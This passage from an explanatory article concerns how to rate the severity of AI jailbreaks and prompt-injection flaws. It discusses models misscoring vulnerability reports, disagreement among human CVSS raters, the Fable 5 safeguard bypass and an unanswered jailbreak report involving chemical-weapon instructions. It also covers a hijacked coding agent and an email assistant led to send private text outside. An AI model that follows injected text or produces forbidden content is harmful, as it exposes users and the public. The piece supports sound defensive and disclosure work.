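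Feng and colleagues examined four reports and traced the errors to three patterns. The models treated harm that a report only mentioned as possible as if it had happened. They inferred from severe damage that the attack had crossed into a system under someone else's control, which CVSS rates separately. Where information was missing, they assumed the worst case. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and added that this might allow further attacks. Every model that gave a usable answer also recorded a serious loss of confidential data, although the flaw disclosed none.

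The researchers then moved the reporter's claims in each report into a separate field that did not count toward the score. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 from the original text, reasoning that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. It gave the reorganized version 4.2. An earlier reorganized version, which stated that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, led to a score of 2.4, so a small change in a summary could move the score by nearly as much as the reorganization itself.

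This was a trial on four reports, and most of the models in the main test are old. It's also hard to know what the right answers were, because Huntr and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed on three of the four reports. For the email-address flaw, Huntr published a score of 8.1 and the database published 3.5.

Scoring only what the demonstration achieved is also a mistake. In another of the four reports, a less capable model rated the flaw by the harmless file that the demonstration had created, which Feng and colleagues think stops too early. They suggest rating the capability that the attacker has immediately after exploiting the flaw. For the email assistant, that is the ability to send private text from a conversation to an outside address. The harm rating should be the same whether a report warns of emptied bank accounts or mentions only an invented passport number.

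### How consistently people rate

People also disagree about how to score flaws, even familiar ones. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS version 3.1. For each of five vulnerabilities, about 60% of the raters said the damage stayed within one system's authority and about 40% said it spread. For the email assistant, that choice moves the score from 6.5 (Medium) to 7.4 (High).

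Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Using the official documents helped, but more than 30% of participants had never consulted them. An earlier study of CVSS version 2 by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarize, found that 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the official one.

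One participant in the 2023 survey admitted choosing "physical access" arbitrarily to lower a score to the Low band, where it seemed to belong. A rater could do the same with a demonstration that looks silly, or raise the score for one that looks frightening. These studies didn't vary how polished a demonstration was, so we don't know how common that is. But raters disagreed enough that a tenth of a point for exploit maturity means very little. Two people will probably learn more by rating a flaw separately in broad bands and then comparing their reasons than one person would by calculating a score to a decimal place.

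### Overreaction and neglect

Officials may have overreacted to a demonstration in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards against hacking. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic withdrew both. Anthropic said at the time that the vulnerabilities found in the demonstration were few, minor and already known. It later reported that several weaker models could find them too, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration's single piece of attack code. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

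If that account is right, the demonstration showed that the safeguards had a gap but gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and while the models were still unavailable, CNAS wrote that the severity remained in dispute. Anthropic has since added the comparison with existing tools to its draft scale. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, just before the flaw became known. Today it would get the lowest rating, because any scanner can find Log4Shell.

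Companies can also give a serious report too little attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that developers grade jailbreak reports by criteria outsiders can't see, and have reason to play the reports down. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of forbidden requests, with evidence that it could produce instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show that anyone read the report and found it unconvincing. Cline is a clearer example of the harm that delay can cause. An attacker hijacked it less than seven weeks after a researcher reported the weakness.

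It makes sense to test a crude demonstration on fairly weak evidence but to ask for stronger evidence before taking a drastic step, because either overreacting or ignoring a real flaw can be the worse mistake. Investigating a false alarm about the email assistant might take an engineer two days, while ignoring a real flaw could expose thousands of people. But withdrawing a widely used product over a minor flaw costs much more than two days of an engineer's work.

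### Does this make every flaw critical?

If raters assume that an attacker will perfect every attack, they may rate everything critical, and then a team can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first. This is a fair objection to a single worst-case score, but it applies much less when harm is rated separately, because even a perfect attack can't do more than the agent's permissions allow. The table shows the expected harm from one attempt for four hypothetical agents.

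| Agent | Harm per success | Success rate today | Success rate after effort | Expected harm today | Expected harm after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page summarizer | $1 | 40% | 95% | $0.40 | $0.95 |
| Email assistant | $50 | 3% | 50% | $1.50 | $25 |
| Email assistant that can write only to saved contacts | $50 | 0% | 2% | $0 | $1 |
| Agent that publishes software | $100,000 | 0.1% | 30% | $100 | $30,000 |

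A team that looked only at success rates would start with the summarizer, whether it used today's rates or the later ones. If the team also considers harm, the summarizer is near the bottom and the publishing agent is far ahead, even though an attack on that agent currently works only once in a thousand attempts. The agents still differ when the team rates attacks as if someone had improved them, and some of the differences grow.

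Ratings that account for attacker effort also vary more than they would if the objection were right. In *BrowseSafe++*, adapted attacks that had to change an application succeeded 91.41% of the time on Kimi K2 but 7.90% on Sonnet 5. A team without adaptive tests can't see such differences, so it should record the rating as unknown rather than default to the highest.

Severity bands that are too narrow at the top can still group many flaws together. Anthropic intends each level of its jailbreak scale to be several times more serious than the one below, which leaves more room between a bad flaw and a disastrous one. Crowding also occurs in ratings that aren't based on the worst case. Wunder and colleagues cite an analysis of CVSS version 2 scores from 1999 to 2009, which found so many vulnerabilities in the medium range that they were hard to rank.

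When two flaws would be equally harmful after effort, a team can first fix the one that is easier to exploit today. The rating after effort is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether an assistant should be able to email strangers. In the table, limiting it to saved contacts lowers the expected harm after effort from $25 to $1, and nobody has to predict which wording an attacker will try.
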